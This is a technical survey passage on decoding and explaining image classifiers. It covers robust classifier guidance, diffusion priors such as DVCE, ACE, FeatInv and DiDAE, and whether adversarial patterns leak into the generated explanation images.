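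Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues generated images using only a robust ResNet-50 in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They drew a starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the pixels of one class, then adjusted it to raise the classifier's score for that class. The results resembled objects of the class, even though the classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet.

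Two common measures of image quality gave conflicting results for these images. The Inception Score, which rises when a separate network labels the images confidently and assigns them to many classes, was 259.0, higher than BigGAN's 233.1. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares that network's activations on generated and real images, was much worse, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which often work on other networks too. An image may therefore contain both recognisable content and adversarial patterns.

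Two of their other tests are closer to reconstruction. In one, they filled in a missing region of a photograph by minimising the robust classifier's cross-entropy with the true label plus a penalty on changes outside the region. This is nearly the decoder's objective, applied to a single image. Many of the results closely resembled the original. The others still tended to look plausible, which is a problem when the image is used as an explanation, because a viewer cannot tell plausible invented content from content that was in the original.

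The other test shrank photographs eightfold and used the robust classifier to sharpen the enlarged versions. The objects looked much sharper than with standard interpolation, but the squared error was only about 5% lower. Most of the visible improvement therefore did not bring the pixels closer to the original.

### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. A robust classifier can also help guide changes to an image when the classifier under study is a different one. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) does this by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

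Their method, DVCE, makes counterfactual images. It adds noise to a photograph, up to the halfway point of the diffusion model's 200 steps, and then removes the noise while steering towards a target class. When an ordinary classifier did the steering alone, the image hardly changed, much as with an adversarial example. DVCE therefore combines two gradients at every step:

1. The diffusion model estimates what the current image would look like without noise.
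2. The method computes the gradient v, the direction that most quickly raises the target class's log-probability under the classifier being explained. It also computes the corresponding gradient r for a robust classifier.
3. If the angle between v and r is at most 30°, DVCE uses r unchanged.
4. If the angle is larger, DVCE projects r onto a cone of directions within 30° of v.
5. DVCE shifts the image along the resulting direction, with a counter-pull towards the original photograph, and continues removing noise.

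The direction on the edge of the cone is

u = cos 30° · v/|v| + sin 30° · r⊥/|r⊥|

where r⊥ is the part of r at right angles to v. The projected gradient is (u·r)u. The cone thus surrounds the ordinary classifier's gradient, and the robust classifier's gradient moves into it. Since u is only 30° from v, a small enough step along it raises the ordinary classifier's probability for the target class.

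In a user study with 20 participants, 62.0% of DVCE's images showed meaningful changes, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two other methods. However, all three methods were explaining a robust classifier, for which DVCE skips the cone projection, so the study did not test that step.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested the cone projection. They edited 300 ImageNet photographs towards similar classes, such as cheetahs towards leopards, with and without the projection, and checked whether other classifiers also assigned the target class. The ranges below cover up to four such classifiers and exclude the robust one, which was used to make the images.

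| Classifier being explained | It assigns the target class: with cone | Without cone | Others assign the target class: with cone | Without cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 36–54% | 5–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 71% | 41–64% | 6–28% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 38–43% | 6–10% |
| AlexNet with random weights | 0% | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |

Without the cone, most edits changed the prediction of the classifier being explained, but few changed the predictions of the other classifiers, as one would expect of adversarial patterns. With the cone, the other classifiers agreed much more often. The network in the last row has random weights and has learned nothing about leopards, yet with the cone, other classifiers assigned the target class to 14–23% of its edits. The recognisable content in those edits must have come from the robust classifier,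 since it almost disappeared without the cone, and some of the agreement in the other rows probably has the same source.

Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every edit that the classifier being explained does not assign to the target class. This would remove all the edits made with the random network, but keep any edit that came mainly from the robust classifier if the ordinary classifier also accepted it.

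In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients while DVCE edited 100 images. The angle exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases, so DVCE almost always projects. This is unsurprising, because two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. In their printed examples, the edits looked much the same when only the robust classifier guided them. They conclude that the changes cannot be attributed solely to the classifier being explained.

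This is surprising because v accounts for three quarters of the squared length of u at the edge of the cone. A possible explanation is that the diffusion model removes most of the noise-like changes along v, leaving the robust classifier's contribution visible.

### Which classifier does the image explain?

The main objection to using a robust classifier is that it changes which network the images explain. Images decoded through a robust version of a classifier explain that robust version. If the robust classifier only guides the edits, they reflect both it and the target classifier. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to DVCE in *Back to the Feature*, arguing that its edits depend on the auxiliary robust model and may no longer faithfully show how the target classifier decides.

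The patch and texture example shows how misleading a robust stand-in for the ordinary classifier could be. The texture contributed 100 of the 104 points of logit difference in the ordinary classifier. With a robust stand-in, the decoder would draw the patch, which is easy to recognise but contributed only four points.

Edits can be recognisable without a robust classifier. Wang and colleagues make counterfactual videos by searching among the outputs of a video diffusion model, using only the target classifier's loss to guide the search towards the desired class. Their emotion classifier was 98.9% accurate on ordinary videos and 0% accurate under attack, yet the edits visibly changed people's facial expressions. The diffusion model keeps the changes natural, so the method still depends on a second network, though not on a second classifier.

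Farid and colleagues filter the target classifier's own gradient. They divide it into patches and compare each one with the direction that a diffusion model associates with the target class. If the angle between the two exceeds a threshold, set between 45° and 55° depending on the dataset, they set the patch to zero. The diffusion model therefore affects where the classifier's gradient can act without replacing its direction.

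A more thorough reply is to make the deployed classifier itself robust, so that no stand-in is needed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that explanations can be both readable and faithful only if the model's training takes both aims into account. In *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers*, Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues (2023) train a classifier together with the generator that makes its counterfactual images. This approach does not help someone who has to explain an existing classifier, and it can make the classifier less accurate.

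### The cost in accuracy

The accuracies below are for ResNet-50 classifiers on unaltered test images. Augustin and colleagues reported the CIFAR figures in 2020, and Engstrom and colleagues reported the ImageNet figures in 2019. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

| Dataset | ε in adversarial training | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
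|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 96.2% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 96.2% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 81.5% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 81.5% | 70.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 3 | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.1% | 57.9% |

The loss of accuracy was greater with a larger ε and on datasets with more classes. Robust training also did not protect the classifier completely. Attacks of size 3 reduced the robust ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 57.9% to 35.2%, so a nearly invisible pattern still changed the prediction for about four in ten of the photographs the classifier had labelled correctly.

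Some methods make a classifier robust with less loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, RATIO with an ε of 0.25 reached 93.5% on unaltered images. Under attacks of size 0.5, it reached 70.5%, compared with 70.4% for the classifier adversarially trained at that size. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a small ε, which stays highly accurate and can still guide image synthesis. In joint training by Bischof and colleagues, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 that detected worm damage in apples fell from 93.2% to 83.6%. That network also had to recognise generated images, so robustness may not account for the whole loss.

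These figures are historical and do not show how much accuracy the best current classifiers lose when trained to be robust. More recently, Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a video classifier to distinguish 60 human actions. It was 54.2% accurate on ordinary videos and 35.8% under attack, but they did not report results for the same classifier without adversarial training for comparison.

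### Robust to which changes?

Adversarial training covers only the changes that the attack is allowed to make. An ℓ2 limit of 3 permits a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. Shifting every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by four brightness steps would be barely visible, but the change has an ℓ2 size of about 6.1, twice the limit. An ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each value separately, could cover that pattern but would exclude a large change to a single pixel. Neither limit applies to a decoder, so it may produce patterns that were not in the classifier's training.

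For this reason, training against several kinds of change can help. The robust classifier in DVCE was trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks (ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes). Augustin and colleagues chose it because an earlier comparison found that such classifiers produced better counterfactual images than those robust to only one kind of attack.

Robustness also does not guarantee that a classifier relies on the object. Santurkar and colleagues trained an ℓ∞-robust classifier to distinguish horses from zebras and found that it relied on backgrounds, so it could not guide image edits that meaningfully changed one animal into the other. However, an edit that changed the grass but not the horse would still be a useful explanation of that classifier.

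### Are adversarial patterns false or just unreadable?

Ilyas and colleagues give a reason to treat adversarial patterns as information about the classifier, not only as something to prevent. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes each image, within the limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, like the faint texture in the earlier example.

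"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether ordinary classifiers learn such features. Each training image received a small adversarial pattern that made an ordinary classifier predict a randomly chosen class, and its label was changed to that class. To a person, almost every new label looks wrong. Yet a new classifier trained on these images reached good accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled test photographs. The patterns must therefore have contained information that also distinguishes the classes in real photographs.

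Another of their experiments resembles decoding with feature matching. They took an unrelated image and adjusted it until an ordinary classifier's activations before the logits matched those for a training image. The adjusted images mostly looked like the ones they started from. New classifiers trained on them, including some with other architectures, still did well on real photographs. So the matched images contained real information about the class, even though they looked wrong to people.

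Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute that non-robust features are useful in general. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary supervised training and three methods that do not need labels. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using each network's learned representations, relative to those of a network trained on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training.

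This limits what we can learn about the world from the patterns, but it matters less for explaining a classifier. If a supervised classifier relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation should include it. Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that methods that force explanations to look natural hide predictive features that the classifier uses.

A pattern can be informative about the classifier and still misrepresent the original image. In the linear case, the decoder's pattern shows what the classifier responds to, but not which of those features the original contained. A classifier may mistake a cat for a dog because of a faint texture in the fur. If the decoder reproduces that texture, the decoded image is accurate but unreadable. If it instead adds another pattern with the same effect on the prediction, the decoded image misrepresents the cause of the mistake. The consistency term is equally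 low in both cases.

Some adversarial patterns may not correspond to a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features. A new classifier trained on these examples cannot learn to recognise the classes. Such patterns reflect a quirk of one trained network rather than a property of the photographs it learned from.

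## Do image priors keep adversarial patterns out?

Image priors keep out many adversarial patterns, but not all. An image prior is a penalty or generative model that restricts a decoder to natural-looking images. Weak priors, such as smoothness penalties, only blur adversarial patterns. Diffusion models, the strongest priors in common use, remove a lot of fine noise, but an attack can still find edits that they don't remove and that change one classifier's prediction without a matching change in what the image shows. Strong priors also fill gaps with plausible content that was not in the activations.

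### From smooth images to natural ones

A smoothness penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi used one called total variation in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. For pixel values xᵢ,ⱼ in row i and column j, its general form is

V(x) = Σ [(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²]^(β/2)

With β = 1, V is total variation in the strict sense, which tolerates a few sharp edges. With β = 2, it is a sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Fine noise makes neighbouring pixels differ, so it raises V.

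The linear example from earlier suggests that this penalty does little to keep adversarial patterns out. With β = 2, the best change d minimises |d|² + μV(d) + L(w·d − g)², and the solution is a blurred copy of the classifier's weights w. At μ = 1, the blurring shrinks the finest checkerboard component to a ninth and leaves broad shifts in brightness unchanged. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, closing the gap of 5 in the 32 by 32 image takes a typical change of about 9.8 brightness steps instead of 8.3. The penalty also blurs the picture in the same way, so it reduces the contrast of fine fur as much as that of fine noise.

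Dosovitskiy and Brox saw visible noise when they trained without a discriminator, and adding one removed it. StylEx also uses a discriminator. But a discriminator excludes only what it has learned to detect. CycleGAN's discriminator evaluated the generated maps during training, and the maps still contained the hidden signal that Chu and colleagues found.

Another option is to freeze a trained generator and search its latent space, the space of vectors that it turns into images. The search can reach only images that the generator can produce. If the vector has 512 numbers, small changes to a 224 by 224 colour image can go in at most 512 independent directions out of 150,528. If the classifier's weights had no special relation to those directions, closing the gap would take about 17 times the pixel change, roughly 20 brightness steps instead of 1.2. The restriction can also exclude real content,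 such as the signs of retinal disease that StylEx's generator could not produce when trained without the classifier.

The training of a diffusion model mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε,

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

and teaches a network to predict ε from xₜ. The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so later steps contain more noise. Generation starts from pure noise. To filter an existing image, a researcher adds a moderate amount of noise and lets the model remove it.

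The added noise would not destroy an adversarial pattern by itself. In the 224 by 224 example, random noise of 20 brightness steps typically changes the logit difference by only about 0.2, because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. An adversarial pattern of 1.2 steps changes it by 5. The denoiser therefore has to remove the pattern, since it rebuilds the fine structure that photographs usually have and drops the rest.

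### What carries over from counterfactual images

Most tests of diffusion priors come from counterfactual methods, which aim to change the classifier's prediction from that of the original image, while a decoder has to reproduce it. The classifier's part of the loss can be identical apart from the target, and an adversarial pattern can satisfy it in both cases. Evidence about which patterns get past a prior therefore also applies to decoders.

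The success rates of counterfactual methods do not carry over to decoders. Reproducing the classifier's prediction for the original image usually takes a smaller change to the pixels than altering that prediction, and a smaller change is easier to hide. Counterfactual methods also start from the original photograph and can copy back any part that was not supposed to change, while a decoder has only the activations.

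### Passing an attack through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, ran an ordinary adversarial attack but put a diffusion filter between the image and the classifier. Their method, ACE, searches for the image x′ that minimises

ℓ(f(F(x′)), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

where F is the filter, y′ the target class, ℓ the cross-entropy and d the distance from the original. The search works as follows:

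1. ACE adds noise to the current image, for one set of face photographs up to step 5 of 50.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in five steps.
3. The classifier receives the cleaned image, and ACE computes the loss for the target class.
4. ACE traces the gradient back through the classifier and all the denoising steps to the pixels.
5. A standard attack moves the pixels along this gradient, and the cycle repeats 50 times.

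A change that the denoiser removes cannot lower the classifier's loss, so the gradient does not push the image towards it. ACE then marks the regions that changed most and runs the denoising again, replacing everything outside those regions with the original at each step. This undoes side effects such as a new hairstyle in an edit that was meant to add a smile.

ACE changed the prediction for over 99% of CelebA face photographs and 99.9% of street scenes. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, the rate ranged from 47% to 97%, depending on the pair and on how ACE measured distance. An unfiltered attack on the same ResNet-50 would probably change the prediction for nearly every image, so the filter seems to block part of the attack. Jeanneret and colleagues did not run the attack without the filter, so it is unknown how much the filter blocks.

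They did vary the final stage. The scores in this table are a version of the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) that compares the edits with a separate set of photographs, so that unchanged pixels don't make the edits look more realistic than they are.

| Version | Smile: flipped | Smile: distance | Age: flipped | Age: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack result, before the final stage | 99.8% | 4.63 | 99.6% | 6.71 |
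| Denoised again, shortened schedule | 100.0% | 10.30 | 99.8% | 9.09 |
| Denoised again, all steps | 93.4% | 4.61 | 93.5% | 6.20 |
| Full ACE | 99.9% | 3.97 | 99.4% | 4.62 |

The attack used a shortened denoising schedule, which saves memory and time. When the researchers used all the diffusion model's steps instead, about 6% of the edits stopped working. Some may have been weak but visible changes that the longer denoising undid. Others may have been patterns that fitted only the shortened filter. Two other attack algorithms were as successful as the standard one but needed twice as many iterations.

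The best evidence that ACE finds visible features comes from photographs of real people. Many edits from "young" to "old" added a frown, so the researchers photographed a person with and without a frown, and the classifier's prediction changed. The edits also suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of smiling. It labelled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they were not, and red make-up raised its confidence. A frown or make-up cannot carry a computed pixel pattern, so these features do affect the classifier. But the researchers used only a few photographs, and they had picked the hypotheses from the clearest edits.

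A later comparison was much less favourable to ACE. It used the non-adversarial flip rate, the share of edits that change the prediction of both the classifier and a second network trained to imitate it (Bender and Morik, 2026, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*). *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 1.2% on synthetic squares, 25.0% on faces and 19.0% on tissue images. Edits that fail to flip the classifier at all also lower this rate, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. Even so, they describe ACE's face edits as faint, low-contrast changes, which suggests that the diffusion filter let some adversarial patterns through.

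### Steering a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier

In classifier guidance, as in DVCE, a classifier steers a diffusion model while the model generates an image. This is difficult because the early images are mostly noise, which ordinary classifiers were not trained on.

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, compared two classifiers of small face photographs, one trained on clean images and one on images with the diffusion model's noise added. They call the second one robust, though it had no adversarial training. As they added noise, the ordinary classifier fell to guessing within the first quarter of the 400 steps. They also measured how much its gradient changed between neighbouring steps:

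S = |∇f(xₜ) − ∇f(xₜ₋₁)| / |xₜ − xₜ₋₁|

This ratio was far higher for the ordinary classifier, so its guidance pointed in a different direction at almost every step. When that classifier alone guided the diffusion model, generation failed to produce images.

The first part of the remedy is to show the classifier an estimate of the finished image instead of the noisy one. The diffusion model's noise prediction ε̂ gives this estimate in one step:

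x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

Earlier methods, including DVCE, had already used this estimate. It restored most of the classifier's accuracy and made the gradients steadier, though not as steady as the noise-trained classifier's. It also takes far more memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model at every step.

Vaeth and colleagues therefore added a running average of the gradients. Each step's guidance is 0.99 times the previous average plus 0.01 times the new gradient. If the erratic part of the gradient were independent from step to step, averaging would shrink that part about fourteenfold and leave the consistent part intact. The average starts at zero, so the unreliable gradients from the noisiest steps have little influence.

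Their clearest result is for synthetic pictures of sports balls, with baseballs as the target. The guiding classifier labeled 29.6% of unguided images and 91.1% of guided ones as baseballs. The Fréchet distance to real baseball pictures, a more independent check because it relies on a different network, also fell from 155.2 to 18.5. A faint pattern could hardly cause such a drop, so most of the guided images probably do show baseballs. For large face photographs, the classifier labeled over 99% of the guided images as female, but the corresponding distance fell by only 7.5, which is weaker evidence of visible change.

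Averaging removes inconsistent gradients, but gradients that are meaningless to people can be consistent. Some of Baluja and Fischer's networks added nearly the same adversarial pattern to every photograph. Gradients toward such a pattern could point in the same direction at every step and survive the averaging.

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the classifier's push with the direction in which the generative model is moving. The generative model is a flow-matching model, which resembles a diffusion model but directly predicts the direction from noise towards a finished image. The method splits the classifier's push into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it. If the part along the direction opposes the model's movement, the method weakens that part, and removes it if the angle between the push and the movement exceeds 120°.

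In the test on smiles, keeping the whole push gave a Fréchet distance of 4.47. Always removing the opposing part reduced the distance to 3.66 but lowered the flip rate from 99.7% to 95.6%. The graded version gave a distance of 2.18 and a flip rate of 99.6%. The part at right angles still passes through unchanged, and it is probably most of the push because there are so many dimensions. This step alone is therefore unlikely to exclude many adversarial patterns.

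### A decoder that leaves the classifier out of its loss

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) presents a diffusion decoder that prevents the problem from arising. It generates a photograph from a classifier's last feature map, which is the grid of activations just before the network averages over positions. For ResNet-50, this grid has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each. The image generator is a small version of Stable Diffusion with frozen weights. A ControlNet, which is a trainable copy of parts of the generator, takes in the feature map and adds its output to that of the frozen layers.

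The decoder is trained only to predict the noise added to ImageNet photographs, given each photograph's feature map. The classifier produces the feature maps but is never run on decoded images during training. Agreement between its predictions for the original and decoded images is measured but not trained for, so the loss does not reward adversarial patterns.

Such a decoder can preserve predictions without a consistency term because it draws one plausible image instead of an average. If it sampled perfectly from the natural images that could have produced the given activations, every sample would have exactly those activations and therefore the original prediction. In the lesion example, a perfect sampler would draw one full-strength lesion in one of the ten places instead of ten faint smudges.

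Neukirch and colleagues tested FeatInv on 10,000 validation images, ten from each ImageNet class. The classifier gave the decoded image the same top class as the original in 63% of cases for ResNet-50, 76% for ConvNeXt and 81% for SwinV2, a vision transformer. The original's top class was among the decoded image's top five in 87%, 94% and 95%, respectively. Other classifiers agreed about as often as the one whose activations FeatInv had decoded, so patterns specific to one network can't explain much of the agreement.

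These rates are well below the perfect sampler's 100%. A consistency term would probably raise them, but then no one could tell how much of the increase came from better content.

### Generators with a built-in classifier or encoder

Two systems from 2026 also change the prediction without following an outside classifier's gradient. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a classifier into the diffusion model. A layer partway through the denoising network predicts named attributes of the face, such as "smiling" or "young", and the rest of the network uses those predictions to remove noise. A user edits a photograph by overriding one of the attributes. The method uses a gradient only to choose where the image may change, and it pulls everything else towards the original.

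On smiles, their system flipped an external classifier's prediction for 97.9% of images, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE that works on compressed images. Their system changed the pixels about 31% less on average, and the DVCE version more often produced glowing teeth and plastic-looking skin. But the system's edits show how its own attribute layer and generator represent a smile, so they explain a different, already deployed classifier only indirectly.

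DiDAE, by Bender and colleagues, trains a diffusion decoder to turn the vectors of an existing, frozen encoder back into images. The decoder is trained to predict noise, as in FeatInv. To edit an image, DiDAE moves its vector along one direction from a dictionary and decodes the result. Each direction ideally stands for one concept, such as hair colour. A linear approximation of the classifier determines which way to move, but no gradient passes from the classifier to the pixels.

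DiDAE's non-adversarial flip rates were 81.9% on the squares, 58.9% on the faces and 58.3% on the tissue images, far above ACE's. It also produced about 48 edits per second on the squares, while the slower gradient-based methods took at least 30 seconds per edit.

But not every change to the vector survived decoding. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, the linear approximation predicted that changing one direction, which adds or removes a water jet, would flip 444 images. The real classifier changed its prediction for 109 of the decoded images, and the encoder confirmed that the intended direction had changed in 92 of these. For another direction, only 4 of 309 predicted flips passed both checks. Checking the decoded image with the real networks is therefore essential, even when an edit looks certain to work in activation space.

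One part of DiDAE's design, its noise code, is unsuitable for finding out what activations contain. DiDAE computes this code from the original photograph before editing, and the code records whatever the encoder's vector leaves out, such as pose, layout and texture. The decoder uses both the code and the vector, so the edited picture still shows the same scene. A viewer who thought the picture was reconstructed from the vector alone would wrongly conclude that the vector contained details that came from the code.

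### Natural images that fool a classifier

An image can look natural and still be adversarial. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) conditioned a generator on one class and searched its latent space for images that a classifier assigned to another. Human raters still saw the intended class. Song and colleagues call these images unrestricted adversarial examples because they do not have to stay close to any original image.

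A decoder with a strong prior and a consistency term could reach the same result. For the cat that the classifier mistook for a dog, the decoder might draw a natural cat on a lawn if the classifier associates lawns with dogs. Every detail would be visible and plausible, and the classifier would again predict "dog". But the original photograph had no lawn, and the classifier made its mistake because of the cat's fur.

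Some of ACE's edits come close to this. To change the prediction for a street scene between "forward" and "slow down", ACE added the colours of traffic lights to buildings. The change is visible and informative about the classifier, but it does not add an actual traffic light. On faces, SCE, a slower method that also uses a diffusion model, had the highest non-adversarial flip rate in the comparison, at 96.5%. According to Bender and colleagues, it often achieved this with masks and textures that do not belong on a face.

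Even an ideal prior would not exclude every pattern that people cannot read. Ilyas and colleagues showed that some adversarial patterns contain information that also distinguishes the classes in real photographs. Natural images contain this kind of fine structure, so a denoiser that models photographs accurately should preserve it.

### Invented and suppressed content

The table below shows how little agreement is needed for an image to look natural. The second column repeats FeatInv's results. For the third column, Neukirch and colleagues averaged each feature map over its positions before decoding, which discards the layout. For the last, they gave the image generator no activations, only a text prompt naming the class and its broader category.

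| Classifier | Same top class, full feature map | Same top class, averaged feature map | Named class recognised, text prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 22% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% | 72% |

With averaged feature maps, the decoder still produced natural-looking images, but about four in five no longer had the same top class as the original. The generator had filled in most of the picture from its learned image prior. You therefore can't tell from how realistic a decoded image looks how much of it came from the activations.

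In the last column, images made from a class name alone had the right top class about as often as FeatInv's reconstructions matched the original's. A decoder could therefore score around 70% by extracting only the class from the activations and inventing a typical example. FeatInv clearly does more for ConvNeXt and SwinV2, since its images also reproduce the original's layout, colours and many details. For ResNet-50, the layout is mostly right but colours and textures often differ. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to ResNet-50's activations, which would mean that the generator supplied those colours and textures itself.

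The generator also draws a picture when no photograph could have produced the activations. Given a weighted average of two photographs' feature maps, FeatInv often drew a sensible scene with the object from one and the background from the other. But the new image's activations usually matched the requested ones least well when both photographs had equal weight, and this mismatch can't be seen in the picture itself.

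Strong priors can also remove unusual content. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces, a combination that is very rare in their training photographs. The DVCE version succeeded for 74.8% of images, with visible flaws, and their own system for 1.3%. They regard the low rate as a strength, because it shows that their system respects the correlations in its data. It can be a serious fault in an explanation, because a system that cannot draw facial hair on a woman's face will hide the fact that a classifier responds to it. A rare disease missing from the generator's training images could vanish from a decoded scan in the same way.

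With varied photographs, a prior may also change far more of the image than the edit requires. Bender and colleagues found that a classifier of railway cars relied partly on a view down the tracks. When DiDAE edited this feature in ImageNet photographs, it often recomposed the whole scene, sometimes leaving no railway car at all. Bender and colleagues suspect that ImageNet classes consist of many separate kinds of image with no natural images in between, so the decoder has to jump from one kind to another. They have not tested this explanation.

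Decoding the same activations several times with different random noise can expose some of the details that the generator invents. In the lesion example, a good sampler would put the lesion in a different place each time, which would show that the activations do not fix its position. The test misses anything the generator invents every time, such as green grass under every cow. Neukirch and colleagues use random noise in a related way to study one feature of the activations. They decode the original and altered feature maps from identical noise, take the difference between the two images, and repeat this for five noise samples. The median difference shows where the image depends on that feature, and details that the generator invents identically in both images cancel out.

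## Does randomising the classifier's input help?

Input randomisation helps, mostly when combined with other restrictions on the image. It changes the decoded image at random, for example by shifting it or adding noise, before the image reaches the classifier. An adversarial pattern then has to work on many versions of the image, so some faint patterns fail and others need a larger change in pixels. But a search that includes the same random changes can find patterns that still work. No published study seems to have trained a decoder with a consistency term both with and without randomisation, so the evidence comes from related systems.

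### The changed objective

Write t for a random transformation, such as a shift, rotation, rescaling, crop or added noise, and Eₜ for the average over all the transformations the researcher allows. The objective becomes

L = R(x, x̂) + λ · Eₜ[C(f(t(x)), f(t(x̂)))]

The reconstruction loss still compares the untransformed images. The average cannot be computed exactly, so each training step estimates it from one or more newly sampled transformations and backpropagates through the classifier, the transformation and the decoder. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this kind of average, called Expectation Over Transformation, as a way to attack classifiers.

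The formula applies the same transformation to both images. A version that needs less computation transforms only the decoded image and compares f(t(x̂)) with f(x). This makes little difference for a one-pixel shift, but it can do harm with crops. Suppose the classifier gives a retinal photograph 0.90 for "diseased", but only 0.10 after a random crop removes the lesion. If the target stays at 0.90, even a perfect copy has a divergence of about 1.76 on that crop. The decoder can reduce this by adding signs of disease, or an adversarial pattern, where the original had neither. Cropping both images in the same way gives a perfect copy a loss of zero.

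*Dreamguider* (2024), a method for steering diffusion models, also applies the same random change to the generated image and the target when the target is an image. When the target is a label or text, it changes only the generated image. *Knowledge distillation* (2021) reports experiments in training one network to copy another's predictions. Accuracy was lower in every setting that gave the two networks different crops than when they received the same crop.

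Transforming the original also changes what the decoder has to match. The activations of the unaltered photograph determine f(x), but usually not the prediction for every crop, so the decoder cannot work out exactly what correction each version needs. But predictions for crops contain information about position. A crop with the lesion and a crop without it get different predictions, so the loss now penalises a lesion drawn in the wrong place.

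### Averaging over shifts

In the linear case, a pattern d moves the logit difference by w·d. If the researcher averages over several shifts of the image, w is in effect replaced by the average of its shifted copies, which is a blurred version of w. Take a pattern of smooth waves across the image and average over eight positions, each one pixel further along. If the waves repeat every P pixels, the fraction of their effect that remains is

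|sin(8π/P) / (8 · sin(π/P))|

| Pattern repeats every | Effect that remains | Pattern strength needed for the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0% | No strength is enough |
| 3 pixels | 12.5% | 8 times |
| 8 pixels | 0% | No strength is enough |
| 16 pixels | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 32 pixels | 90% | 1.1 times |
| 64 pixels | 97% | 1.03 times |

If a pattern has a period of two pixels, each one-pixel shift reverses its effect, so the eight contributions cancel. A pattern with a period of 64 pixels hardly changes over the eight positions. Shifting therefore removes fine patterns and leaves broad ones almost unchanged, whether or not the patterns mean anything to a person.

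If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, averaging over 64 positions, eight in each direction, shrinks the length of w by a factor of eight. In the 224 by 224 example, closing the logit gap of 5 then takes a typical change of about 9.5 brightness steps instead of 1.2, and a person might notice a change that large.

Convolutional networks lose much less than this. A linear classifier has a separate weight for each position, but a convolutional layer applies the same small filters everywhere, and later layers combine the responses from different positions. A filter that responds to a fine checkerboard responds just as strongly when the checkerboard moves by a pixel. If a classifier ignored shifts completely, averaging its predictions over shifted copies would change nothing. Real networks don't ignore shifts completely. Because of aliasing, their response to a fine pattern depends partly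 on how it lines up with their inner grids, and random shifts weaken that part of the response.

### Averaging over noise

Adding noise doesn't help if the classifier is linear. The noise averages to zero, so the expected logit difference stays at w·d, and a loss that squares this difference rises on average only by a constant. Noise can help only because real classifiers are nonlinear. The gradient of the averaged prediction is the average of the gradients at many nearby images, so the parts that vary erratically between images tend to cancel.

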